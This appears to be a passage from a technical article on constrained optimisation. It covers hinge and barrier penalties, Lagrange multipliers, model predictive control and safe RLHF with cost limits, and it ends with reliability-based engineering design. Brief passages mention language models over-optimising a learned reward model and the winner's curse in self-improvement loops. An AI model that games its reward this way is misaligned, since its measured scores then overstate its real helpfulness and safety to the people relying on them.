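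Correcting one violated limit can also break another. *Constrained Deep Networks* (Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues, 2019) studies networks that outline objects in images, with limits on properties such as the size of the outlined region. A hinge has zero slope while its limit is satisfied, so it does not stop training from breaking that limit while correcting another. The network can then swing between the two. A barrier would push back before the second limit broke, but an ordinary barrier needs a starting network that already meets every limit, which is hard to find. Kervadec and colleagues extended the barrier so that it also works from outside the allowed region. In their segmentation experiments, this gave better accuracy, fewer violations and steadier training than earlier methods for constrained networks, particularly with many limits.

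### Soft constraints that hold: model predictive control

Penalties have their strongest record in model predictive control, a method for running machines and industrial plants. At each time step, the controller measures the state of the system, such as temperatures or speeds, and computes the best sequence of inputs over a short horizon. It applies only the first input, then repeats the process. In the standard version for linear systems, the optimisation problem is convex, so the theory of exact penalties applies directly.

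Engineers soften some limits because a disturbance can push the system into a state from which no input can meet them all. If the limits are hard, the problem then has no solution and the controller has no input to apply. Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023), in *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming*, typically keep hard limits for actuators, safety and stability, and soften those for comfort or performance. An alternative is to drop the limits for the first part of the horizon and enforce them from the earliest time they can hold. This ends the violations as soon as possible, but they can be large until then.

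With an exact penalty, the softened controller behaves exactly like the hard-constrained one whenever the limits can be met. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (Jerez, Goulart and colleagues, 2013) uses a penalty with a linear and a squared term. For the penalty to be exact, the linear weight must exceed the largest Lagrange multiplier. Exactness doesn't require the squared term, but the paper's analysis relies on it to guarantee stable results on cheap chips with limited numerical precision.

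The multipliers change with the state of the system, so the weight has to be large enough for every starting state from which the limits can be met. Jerez and colleagues write that the required weight is generally unknown in advance and that designers tune it. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, proposed a way to compute a lower bound on it. According to Falsone and colleagues, the method has to list every possible combination of active constraints. With 20 limits, there could be over a million. Kerrigan and Maciejowski themselves judged the method computationally intensive.

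*An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* notes that the penalty may lose exactness if the linear term is too small, but gives an example in which a large linear term may be harmful.

When the limits can't be met, a large enough weight still gives a sensible answer. Falsone and colleagues prove that, as the weight grows, the controller first minimises the sum of the violations and then picks the option with the best objective value among those that achieve that minimum. If the rolling mill couldn't make plate thicker than 0.8, a linear hinge of weight 2 would choose 0.8, the available thickness closest to what the customer asked for.

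## Fixed weights that fail and weights adjusted during training

In model predictive control, the problems are usually convex and the penalties are hinges, whereas neural-network training often uses a non-convex objective and a fixed weighted sum.

A fixed weighted sum needs a much more precise weight than a hinge. For the plate that costs t², a linear hinge works at any weight of 2 or more. The fixed weighted sum, t² + w × (1 − t), is lowest at t = w/2, so only a weight of exactly 2 gives the required thickness of 1. A weight of 3 gives a thickness of 1.5, and a weight of 1 gives 0.5.

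Ramirez and colleagues accept that the Lagrange multiplier is a suitable weight when the problem is convex, although other designs may tie with the best allowed design. In a non-convex problem, there may be no suitable weight.

### A problem that no fixed weight solves

Their example has a single variable, x, which can lie anywhere from 0 to π/2 (about 1.57). The limit can be any number between 0 and 1. With a limit of 0.5, the problem is:

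minimise cos x, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5

As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best design has the largest x that the limit allows. That is x = π/6, or about 0.52, where sin x is exactly 0.5 and cos x is about 0.87.

The fixed weighted sum is cos x + w × sin x, leaving out a constant that makes no difference. Its graph is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and w at x = π/2, which leaves these possibilities:

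- With a weight below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit.
- With a weight above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 and the objective has its worst possible value.
- With a weight of exactly 1, the two ends tie.

Setting the weight to the Lagrange multiplier, about 0.58, doesn't help. The sum is then 1.15 at the intended answer, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.58 at x = π/2. The slopes of the two terms cancel at the intended answer, as the KKT conditions require, but that point is a maximum of the sum. Gradient descent therefore moves away from it, to x = 0 if it starts just below and to x = π/2 if it starts just above.

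With a linear hinge, the total cos x + w × max(0, sin x − 0.5) is lowest at the correct point, π/6, for any weight w above about 1.73, because the graph now bends at the limit. Gradient descent can still miss that minimum. With a weight of 2, a run that starts at x above about 1.11 ends at π/2.

### The shape of the trade-off curve

A plot of the possible designs explains the difference between the plate and the cosine example. Each design is a point, with the objective on the horizontal axis and the constraint function on the vertical axis, and lower is better on both. The trade-off curve, or Pareto front, consists of the designs for which neither value can be lowered without raising the other.

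Designs with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weight sets the line's slope. Minimising the total means sliding this line down and to the left as far as it can go while still touching the curve. If the curve bows towards the lower left, as it does for the plate that costs t², the line last touches it at a single point. Changing the weight tilts the line and moves that point smoothly along the curve.

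In the cosine example, the curve is a quarter circle that bulges the other way, up and to the right. The sliding line passes the bulge and last touches the curve at one of its ends. The curve for the plate with bulk discounts, which costs √t, also bulges this way.

A constraint instead selects the leftmost point of the curve that lies on or below a horizontal line at the limit. This works for a curve of any shape.

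Engineers knew about these difficulties long before deep learning. In *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (1997), Das and Dennis described weighted sums as a standard technique for finding trade-off curves. Jonas Degrave and Ira Korshunova brought the point to machine learning in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021), which compares gradient descent to a pebble rolling down a tilted plane. If the trade-off curve bulges, the pebble rolls to one end or the other, and changing the weight mainly changes how many starting points lead to each end.

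Degrave and Korshunova say that most real curves both sag and bulge. On such a curve, a slight change in the weight can make the result jump from one sagging stretch to another. Nobody can draw the curve for a large network, so a researcher who sees these jumps may conclude only that the weight needs more tuning. Ramirez and colleagues note that checking the curve's shape near the limit would require solving the constrained problem first.

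Physics-informed neural networks are a practical example. These networks approximate the solutions of physical equations, and their training objective usually includes the equations with fixed weights. The resulting solution typically either violates the equations or satisfies them but performs much worse.

### The cost of finding a weight

Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most 50% of its connections. To find a suitable weight, they started with one value that was too low and one that was too high, then repeatedly tried the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

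| Run | Weight | Connections in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search stopped at the seventh run because its result, 50.5%, was within one percentage point of the target, though slightly over the limit. A method that adjusts the weight during training can reach the target in one run. In a timing test, this adjustment lengthened a run of about eight minutes by only 1.6%.

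This experiment is good evidence about how much effort tuning takes, but not about accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues argue that an unnecessarily sparse network performs worse, but all seven networks scored at least 99.96% on the training data, including the one with only a quarter of its connections.

Their other experiment does show a loss of accuracy. A simple classifier had to sort 400 points into two equal classes while giving the first class an average probability of at least 70%. Since only half of the points belong to that class, the requirement conflicts with accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues tried zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for an adjustable weight. A selection of the results:

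| Value | Fixed weight: average probability | Fixed weight: accuracy | Adjustable weight: average probability | Adjustable weight: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.3% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

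No fixed weight in the sweep hit the target. The closest overshot it by 5 percentage points and gave about 10 points less accuracy than the adjustable weight. The adjustable weight hit the target at all but the five smallest of the 20 step sizes. At those five, it grew too slowly or not at all.

Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep between 1 and 2.15 might well find a fixed weight that works. A fixed weight of 1.83 probably would work, since the adjustable weight settled there. The experiment therefore shows that step sizes are easier to choose than weights. Sometimes no weight works, as the cosine example shows.

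In an older robotics test, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) found a similarly narrow gap between too little weight and too much. Their paper, *Constrained Policy Optimization*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The program controlled a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a zone narrower than the circle.

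With a fixed penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued the reward and far exceeded the safety limit. With a weight of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. The penalty applied to all of the safety cost, not just the excess over the limit, so the objective was a fixed weighted sum of reward and safety cost. Achiam and colleagues' method calculates a new multiplier at every update and also limits how far each update can change the robot's behaviour. It found a balance between reward and safety without hand-tuning.

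### What a fixed weight hides

A fixed weight also makes it easier to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Suppose a lender wants a classifier with no gap in how it treats two groups. If the gap is a constraint, allowing a gap of 2% means changing a number that everyone can read. With a fixed weight, a developer can get the same result by lowering the weight, which looks like ordinary tuning, and then report only the accuracy. A careful developer could still measure and publish the gap, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, but the training objective would not state how large a gap is allowed.

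Ramirez and colleagues don't extend this criticism to classical penalties on violations or to soft preferences. A hard limit on a preference would impose a stricter cutoff than the problem justifies.

### Adjusting the weight by gradient ascent

The simplest way to adjust a weight during training is to raise it while the design breaks the requirement and lower it while the design has slack. Each round has two updates:

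1. new λ = max(0, old λ + s × g(x))
2. new x = old x − η × (gradient of f + new λ × gradient of g)

Here s is the step size for the multiplier. The method is called gradient descent–ascent because x moves downhill on f + λ × g while λ moves uphill. A fixed weighted sum is the special case where s is zero.

Any point where the method settles satisfies the KKT conditions. The multiplier stops changing only if g(x) is zero, or if λ is already zero and the design has slack. But the method may never settle, as the plate with cost t shows. With a starting thickness of 2, λ = 0 and both step sizes set to 0.1, the plate reaches a thickness of 1 after ten steps, as it did under gradient descent. The multiplier is still zero at that point because no violation has occurred yet.

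The plate keeps thinning until λ reaches 1, by which time its thickness is close to 0. λ keeps rising while the plate is too thin, and is about 2 when the thickness returns to 1. With λ above 1, the plate keeps thickening to about 2, by which time λ has fallen back to 1 and is still dropping. The cycle repeats about every 63 steps. The average thickness over a cycle is close to 1, but the thickness at any given step can be almost anything from 0 to 2.

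Updating both numbers at the same time is worse. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) works through a problem of this type and shows that each step moves away from the answer. For the plate, the distance from the answer grows by about 0.5% a step.

Whether the cycles die out depends on how the weighted sum curves. If the plate's cost is t², the sum curves upwards and gradient descent–ascent settles at a thickness of 1. In the cosine example, the sum curves downwards and the cycles grow. When Ramirez and colleagues tried the plain method on it, the design oscillated around the answer or got stuck at one end of the range. In a follow-up post, Degrave and Korshunova attribute this failure to the intended answer being a saddle point of the weighted sum, which gradient descent cannot find.

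The multiplier can also lag behind changes in the design. Achiam and colleagues compared their method with one that updated the multiplier gradually. The four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th round of training. Running required a higher multiplier, and the safety cost spiked before the updates could catch up. In simpler tasks, starting from a multiplier of 1,000 kept the policies safe but could substantially reduce the reward.

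### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969 papers by Hestenes and Powell, combines the multiplier with a squared penalty. With a multiplier λ and a penalty weight w, it minimises

f(x) + max(0, λ + w × g(x))² / (2w)

If λ is zero, this is an ordinary squared hinge, which leaves some violation. A positive λ gives the penalty a slope at the boundary, so it can balance the slope of the cost without any violation. The procedure is:

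1. Minimise the expression above for the current λ.
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + w × g(x)).
3. Repeat until the violation is small enough.

For the plate with cost t and a weight of 10, the first round starts from λ = 0 and gives a thickness of 0.9, the same as the squared hinge. The update then raises λ to 10 × 0.1 = 1, which is the exact multiplier, so the second round gives a thickness of exactly 1.

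If the plate costs t², the method needs more rounds:

| Round | λ at the start | Thickness | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.833 | 1.667 |
| 2 | 1.667 | 0.972 | 1.944 |
| 3 | 1.944 | 0.995 | 1.991 |

The violation shrinks to a sixth of its size in each round while the weight stays at 10. A squared hinge alone would need a weight of 430 to match the third round, and gradient descent would then need much smaller steps. The thickness approaches 1 from below, so stopping early still leaves a plate that is slightly too thin. Designers of magnet coils for stellarators, a type of fusion device, also use the method.

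The squared term also adds the curvature that the cosine example lacks. With a limit of 0.5, any penalty weight above about 1.54 changes the intended answer from a local maximum to a local minimum.

Training a large network to completion for every multiplier update would take too much computation, so researchers usually take a single gradient step between updates. They damp the cycles with proportional–integral (PI) control, a technique from control engineering. The weight then depends on the current violation as well as the sum of past violations, so it responds sooner.

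*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025), by Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, proves that the two methods are equivalent when each multiplier update follows a single gradient step. In that setting, the widely used dual optimistic ascent therefore has the same guarantees as the classical augmented Lagrangian method. The paper recommends using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly in other settings, where the equivalence doesn't hold.

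Ramirez and colleagues used PI updates to solve the cosine example at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8, in 1,000 steps each. But damping adds another number to tune, and the multiplier may keep fluctuating if training estimates the violation from small batches of data. The researchers regard these two problems as the main obstacles to making constrained training routine.

### Adjustable weights in language-model training

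Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score highly on a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. The objective normally includes a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model.

Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human judgments to train two separate models, a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harmfulness. Training maximises the reward, minus the KL penalty, while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. The weight on the cost is a Lagrange multiplier that changes during training. Related work uses constraints to stop a model from over-optimising its reward.

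Li and colleagues point out that Safe RLHF and similar methods don't guarantee that the final model is close to the best one the constraints allow. Standard theory covers only the average over the whole run, but developers release the last model. Their 2026 method predicts the next policy and multipliers, then uses those predictions to take the actual step, so the multipliers can respond before a violation has fully developed.

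The last model produced by training provably converges to the best allowed one if training can choose any probability for every answer. For a real network, which can't represent every such choice, the proof shows only that training gets close, and how close depends on estimation errors and the network's limitations. The proof also assumes that some policy meets every limit with room to spare.

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, avoid the cycles differently. They use a formula that gives the exact best policy for any given multiplier, so they only have to find the multiplier. They prove that the violation is at most the error in the fitted reward model plus a term that shrinks in proportion to the number of steps.

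Choosing the multiplier's step size was still a problem. The basic step size in the experiment works out to about 0.00002. The experiment instead used a rule, not covered by the proof, that multiplies this step size by 100 to 10,000 depending on the distance to the limit, among other adjustments.

### Limits that hold only on average

All these language-model methods limit the average cost over many prompts and answers. Suppose harmless answers have a cost of −1, harmful ones have a cost of 9, and the average may not exceed 0. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten meets the limit exactly. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee does not apply to individual prompts or responses, or to a different mix of prompts.

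Limiting an average can reward occasional severe violations. In the cosine example, suppose the limit of 0.5 applies to the average of sin x over many uses. Choosing x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half meets the limit and gives an average objective of 0.5, better than the 0.87 from always using π/6. But sin x is then 1, twice the limit, in half of the uses.

Mixing designs this way fills in the bulge of the trade-off curve. A language model already samples its answers at random, so the theory can treat safe RLHF as a convex problem. This is also why a single well-chosen weight can work for such a model, even though the same approach fails when choosing a single x.

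Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, distinguish limits on the total over a run from limits at each step. A limit on the total suits energy use, but preventing collisions requires a limit at each step. They report that methods which put safety into the training objective rarely produce policies with no violations, even after training settles. Their method trains the policy with a linear hinge, then corrects each proposed action in up to 20 small adjustments before the robot carries it out.

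A limit that holds on the training data may also fail on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a fixed penalty has the same weakness.

### An adjusted weight still lands on the limit

Adjusting the weight during training removes the need to guess it in advance, but still leaves the design on the boundary. Any slack lowers the weight, which lets the optimiser use up the slack to improve the objective. In the classification test, the successful runs ended with average probabilities between 69.93% and 70.00%. In Achiam and colleagues' simpler tasks, the safety cost rose almost exactly to its limit.

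Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show this mathematically and experimentally in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. Without changing the language model, their method samples several answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward − λ × cost. Raising λ never increases the average cost of the best policy, so a binary search on a small set of prompts can find the smallest λ that keeps the average cost within the limit. If that λ is positive, the average cost equals the limit exactly.

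In tests on two language models of about 3 billion parameters, the calibrated value of λ "sits at the boundary", as Chittepu and colleagues put it. Smaller values broke the limit, while larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

Latham and Moharrami ran the experiment with the clearest numbers. They used about 74,000 prompts, each with two existing answers, and the policy set the probability of choosing each answer. The policy had to maximise a safety score while keeping the average helpfulness score above a floor, set 70% of the way from the reference policy's score to the highest score available.

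| Policy or level | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −0.8867 |
| Required floor | −0.6473 |
| Trained policy, training data | −0.6479 |
| Trained policy, test data | −0.6287 |
| Highest score available (calculated from the floor) | about −0.545 |

The safety score improved from −1.90 to −1.60, and helpfulness ended 0.0006 below the floor. More helpful policies were available, but training didn't reward helpfulness above the floor. The policy scored above the floor on about 7,000 test prompts because the prompts were different, since nothing in the training aimed for a surplus. These scores come from fitted models, so they don't show that people would find the answers helpful enough.

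A margin has to be part of the stated limit. Achiam and colleagues included one by increasing the safety cost by the predicted risk of soon entering an unsafe area. Chittepu and colleagues suggest repeating the calibration on resampled prompts and using one of the higher values of λ that result.

Latham and Moharrami also offer a conservative version of their method, which raises the floor by the largest error they expect in the helpfulness model. The resulting policy meets the original floor on the true scores with high probability, but its safety score is somewhat lower. If the method can't confirm that any policy meets the higher floor, it stops without returning one.

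## What small errors do to a design on the boundary

In the examples so far, every plate was exactly as thick as the optimiser specified, and the formula for its strength was exact. In practice, rolled plates vary in thickness, and engineers estimate strength from tests and simulations. A plate on the boundary has no margin to absorb the resulting errors.

### Errors in manufacturing

Suppose the thickness of each plate differs from the specified thickness, t, by a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, and a plate fails if it is thinner than 1. The failure probability is

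Φ((1 − t) / 0.02)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with average 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

| Specified thickness | One way to arrive at it | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Squared hinge of weight 100 | 69% |
| 1.00 | Hard constraint, or linear hinge of weight 2 | 50% |
| 1.01 | Barrier of strength 0.01 | 31% |
| 1.04 | Margin of two standard deviations | 2.3% |
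| 1.06 | Margin of three standard deviations | 0.13% |

So even with an exact penalty, half the plates fail. Adding 6% more material reduces that to about one in 740.

A design with several active constraints has to meet all of them despite small errors. If the errors are independent and each constraint has an even chance of holding, the chance of meeting all k constraints is 1 in 2 to the power k. That would be 1 in 8 for the three active limits on the hydraulic cylinder, and 1 in 1,024 for ten limits. If the errors share a cause that pushes every limit the same way, the chance stays at one half.

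The violation can also be far larger than the error that causes it. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, examined PILOT4, a 1,000-variable linear problem from a standard test library. One constraint requires a sum to be at least about 23.4, and the optimal solution meets that limit exactly. When they changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.1%, the solution broke the constraint half the time, and the average violation was 125% of the required value.

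This happens because the terms of the sum nearly cancel. One positive term is about 105,000, and the negative terms add up to slightly less. An error of 0.1% in all the negative terms can therefore change the sum by about 105, more than four times the required value.

PILOT4 was the worst of the 90 problems in the study, but in 13 of them, errors of just 0.01% in the coefficients could make the solution violate some constraint by more than 50%. Ben-Tal and colleagues add that errors in carrying out a solution have the same effect, so better data alone would not prevent these violations.

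### Errors in the estimates used to choose a design

Errors in the strength estimate cause a separate problem, because the optimiser uses the estimate to choose the design. Suppose the required strength is 1 and a designer has 100 candidates, each with a true strength of 0.98. Each candidate's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02.

A candidate passes if its error is at least +0.02, which happens about 16% of the time. About 16 candidates should pass, and the chance that none does is roughly 1 in 30 million. Every candidate that passes is too weak, but their estimated strengths average about 1.01, so they appear to have a small margin.

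Manufacturing errors vary from plate to plate, so some plates at t = 1 are thick enough, but here every copy of the chosen design has a true strength of 0.98. Rechecking the first test's data would not reveal the shortfall. A fresh test usually would, because a candidate that passed the first test still has only a 16% chance of passing the second.

Including some good candidates doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If 10 of the 100 have a true strength of 1.02, about 8 of those should pass, along with about 14 weak ones. If weaker designs are cheaper, an optimiser that picks the cheapest passing candidate will then choose a weak one.

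*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect. If people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives the size of this gap for three options. If all three are equally good, the chosen option's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average is 0.54 (the original paper printed 0.22). If they are two standard deviations apart, it falls to 0.21, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate.

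With 100 equally good options, the estimate for the winner is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations. This error grows slowly with the number of options.

Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, apply the winner's curse to sequences of decisions, such as maintenance schedules, that must stay within a budget. Keeping only the strategies whose estimated cost is within the budget favours those whose cost is underestimated. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) makes a similar calculation for language-model systems that keep a change if it improves their measured score. Training with a learned reward model can go wrong in the same way.

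Kim and Jang also calculate how far such errors can weaken a guarantee. In a digital-health trial with 349 participants, they compared 17 strategies for sending prompts and allowed each up to a 20% chance of exceeding the budget. Because the trial only estimated those chances, the limit they could guarantee with 95% confidence was about 30%. By the same formula, a hundred times as many strategies would raise that limit only to about 33%. However, the formula covers a fixed list of candidates, and an optimiser with continuous variables has infinitely many.

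Smith and Winkler recommend correcting each estimate with Bayesian methods, which combine it with what the designer knew beforehand. Suppose the true strengths of candidates like these have a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the same as the estimation error. The best guess for a candidate is then halfway between 0.98 and its estimate. A candidate therefore needs an estimated strength of 1.02 for its expected strength to reach 1, and at that point it has only a 50% chance of being strong enough.

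### Safety factors

The oldest remedy is to make the design stronger than the calculation requires. According to Ben-Tal and colleagues, engineers usually increase safety-related dimensions, for example by making the bars in a railway bridge 30% to 50% thicker.

A safety factor is easy to apply, but the same factor can be too small for one requirement and wasteful for another. A factor of 1.06 leaves a 0.13% probability of failure if the error has a standard deviation of 0.02, but 27% if the standard deviation is 0.1. In *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization*, Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues (2021) argue that adding margins after the optimisation is imprecise and makes designs too conservative. They also argue that treating risk within the optimisation could let aircraft and spacecraft carry more without becoming less safe.

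Ben-Tal and colleagues are more sympathetic to large margins, which also allow for inaccurate models and rare conditions. For a plate whose only known error has a standard deviation of 0.02, a factor of 1.3 leaves a margin of 15 standard deviations. That is far more than the known error requires, but it also protects against errors that nobody thought to include.

### Shifting the threshold

Instead of thickening the finished plate, the designer can ask the optimiser for a thickness of 1 + d, where d is the margin. A linear hinge of weight 2 then gives exactly 1 + d. A squared hinge still leaves a shortfall of 1/w, now measured from 1 + d, so the thickness is

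t = 1 + d − 1/w

The penalty therefore uses up part of the margin. With d = 0.06 and a weight of 100, the thickness is 1.05 and the failure probability is 0.62%, more than four times the 0.13% the designer wanted. With a weight of 10, the thickness is 0.96 and nearly 98% of the plates fail.

To leave a real margin of 0.06, the designer has to set d to 0.06 + 1/w, or more generally 0.06 + λ/w, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. This correction depends on the price of material. If the price of steel triples and d stays at 0.06, the plate with w = 100 shrinks to 1.03, and its failure probability rises to 6.7%.

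### Averaging the penalty over the errors

Another approach includes the random error in the penalty, so the optimiser charges each design for its average shortfall. With e for the error, the quantity to minimise is

t + w × average of max(0, 1 − t − e)

Thickening the plate slightly reduces the shortfall only when the plate would otherwise fail. The averaged penalty therefore has a slope of −w × (failure probability), and the total is lowest where

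failure probability = 1/w

A weight of 2 gives a failure probability of 50% and a thickness of 1.00. A weight of 100 gives 1% and a thickness of 1.047, and a weight of 1,000 gives 0.1% and a thickness of 1.062. Without averaging, all three weights give a thickness of exactly 1.

The squared hinge does much worse because it penalises small shortfalls very lightly. After averaging, a weight of 100 still leaves the plate slightly too thin, at 0.996. Reaching 1.06 takes a weight of about 130,000.

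In most problems, the average has no simple formula, so the optimiser estimates it from random samples of the error. Designers of stellarator coils do this for errors in coil shape.

What the designer averages also matters. Averaging only the cost doesn't change the plate's optimal design, because the average of t + e is t. *A novel reliability-based robust design multi-objective optimization formulation applied in chemical engineering* (Libotte, Lobato and colleagues, 2021) averages the objective over a neighbourhood of each design to make its performance less sensitive to noise, and treats reliability as a separate goal. In the paper's heat-exchanger example, the exchanger needs more area, and so costs more, if the designer asks for more robustness or more reliability.

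### Limiting the failure probability

Reliability-based design makes the failure probability itself the constraint. Tu, Choi and Park (1999), in *A New Study on Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, give the standard form:

minimise cost, subject to failure probability ≤ p

If p is 0.13%, the cheapest plate has a thickness of 1.06. Kanno (2021), in *Structural Reliability under Uncertainty in Moments*, proves the general rule. If the errors follow a bell curve and the constraint function is roughly linear over their range, limiting the failure probability to p is equivalent to requiring a margin of κ standard deviations, where κ = −Φ⁻¹(p). Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A limit of 1% requires 2.33 standard deviations, and 0.1% requires 3.09.

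Moustapha and colleagues state the same limit as a quantile. The designer requires the thickness that 95% of plates exceed to be at least 1, rather than requiring that at most 5% of plates fail. Both versions give t = 1.033 for the plate. The researchers used 95% quantiles for their car-body parts because they considered this conservative enough, and such quantiles are much easier to estimate than very small failure probabilities.

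Small failure probabilities take a lot of computation to estimate. Tu and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that estimating a failure probability of 0.1% takes at least 10,000 simulations. The optimiser needs a new estimate for every design it considers, so many methods approximate the boundary between working and failing with a straight line near the most likely point of failure.

The extra material can be modest. Kanno minimised the volume of two trusses while limiting how much they give under load. Limiting the probability of failure to 1%, with some uncertainty about the average and spread of the errors, added 3.9% to the volume of a two-bar truss and 7.8% to that of a 29-bar truss.

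### Counting how badly a design fails

A failure probability counts a plate that is slightly too thin the same as one that is half the required thickness. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example of a load that exceeds a structure's strength by 0.01 or 100 kilonewtons. Each case counts as one failure, although the second could be a catastrophe.

They recommend a superquantile, also called conditional value-at-risk, which is the average outcome among the worst cases. For example, the designer might require the thinnest 1% of plates to average at least 1 in thickness. If the errors follow a bell curve, this raises the specified thickness only from 1.047 to 1.053.

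The difference is much larger if failures can be severe. Suppose one plate in 200 also has a flaw that removes 0.5 from its thickness. A limit of 1% on the failure probability allows all the flawed plates to fail, so the specified thickness rises only to about 1.05, and a flawed plate is about 0.55 thick. The superquantile also accounts for the depth of the flaw, so it requires a thickness of about 1.28. Flawed plates still fail, but their average thickness is 0.78.

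Superquantiles also make optimisation easier. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that superquantiles keep a convex problem convex, whereas a limit on the failure probability may not. But superquantiles depend on the most extreme errors, about which designers usually have the least data.

### A topology study with a limit on failure probability

Maghazeh, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Based Topology Optimization Using Large Deviation Theory*, applied a limit on the probability of failure to problems with thousands of variables. Topology optimisation is a method for choosing where to put material within a given space. Their objective combined how much the structure deforms under load with how much material it uses.

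The study enforced the limit with a squared hinge. The penalty was proportional to

max(0, ln P − ln p)²

where P is the design's failure probability and p is the allowed value. The logarithms keep the penalty manageable when P changes by factors of ten or more.

Gradient descent also needs the slope of ln P, which is hard to estimate when failures are rare. Large deviation theory approximates the probability of rare events and gives a formula for this slope. The program drew 10 random samples of the load and material properties at each step and gave more weight to samples that brought the structure closer to failure. Every 20 steps, it re-estimated the failure probability with a more careful simulation.

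One test used an L-shaped steel beam under an uncertain load. The beam failed if the stress exceeded the steel's yield strength, and the allowed failure probability was 0.001. Because the penalty disappears below this limit, the failure probability could vary widely around it, so the program used a shifted threshold of 0.0005, half the allowed value.

The failure probability settled near the allowed value. A final simulation with 200,000 samples put it at 0.0012, compared with 0.0158 for a design optimised for average performance without the reliability constraint. The safer beam filled 28% of the available space instead of 26%, so a small amount of extra material made failure about 13 times less likely.

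| Structure | Allowed failure probability | Result with the limit | Result without the limit | Space filled, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular beam | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.16 | 65% and 31% |
| L-shaped beam | 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.0158 | 28% and 26% |
| 3D cantilever | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.047 | 23% and 19% |

The L-shaped beam's failure rate of 0.0012 is slightly above its limit of 0.001, although Maghazeh and colleagues describe the beam as satisfying the limit. That rate means about 240 failures in 200,000 samples, when the limit allows 200, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The rate is also more than twice the program's target. The cause could be the squared hinge, which normally leaves some violation, or noise in the estimates that guided the search.

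For the rectangular beam, the study also tried an older method called SORA, which repeatedly optimises the design, finds the most likely way for it to fail, and shifts the constraint to prevent that failure. SORA used a straight-line approximation to estimate the failure probability, and its final design had a true failure probability of 0.04, four times the limit. The optimiser had found a design at the edge of the approximate limit, which was well outside the real one.

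### When the error model is wrong

All these methods move the design away from the original boundary, but the optimiser still removes any material that the new limit doesn't require. The plate of thickness 1.06 is on the boundary of "at most 0.13% may fail", just as the plate of thickness 1 was on the boundary of "at least 1 thick". Having no material to spare is acceptable only if the error model is right.

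If the standard deviation is really 0.03 instead of 0.02, the failure probability at 1.06 is 2.3%, about 17 times the limit. A mill that consistently rolls plates 0.02 too thin has the same effect.

The L-shaped beam is similarly sensitive. Its load averaged 55 newtons, with a standard deviation of 20. Stress in the model is proportional to the load, so a failure probability of 0.0012 means the beam fails above roughly 116 newtons. If the standard deviation were 25, the failure probability would be about 0.008, eight times the allowed value.

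The shape of the error distribution matters even more. Kanno also gives a margin of √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations for a designer who knows only the average and standard deviation of the errors and wants the limit to hold for any distribution that matches them.

| Allowed failure probability | Thickness if errors follow a bell curve | Thickness if only the average and spread are known |
|---|---|---|
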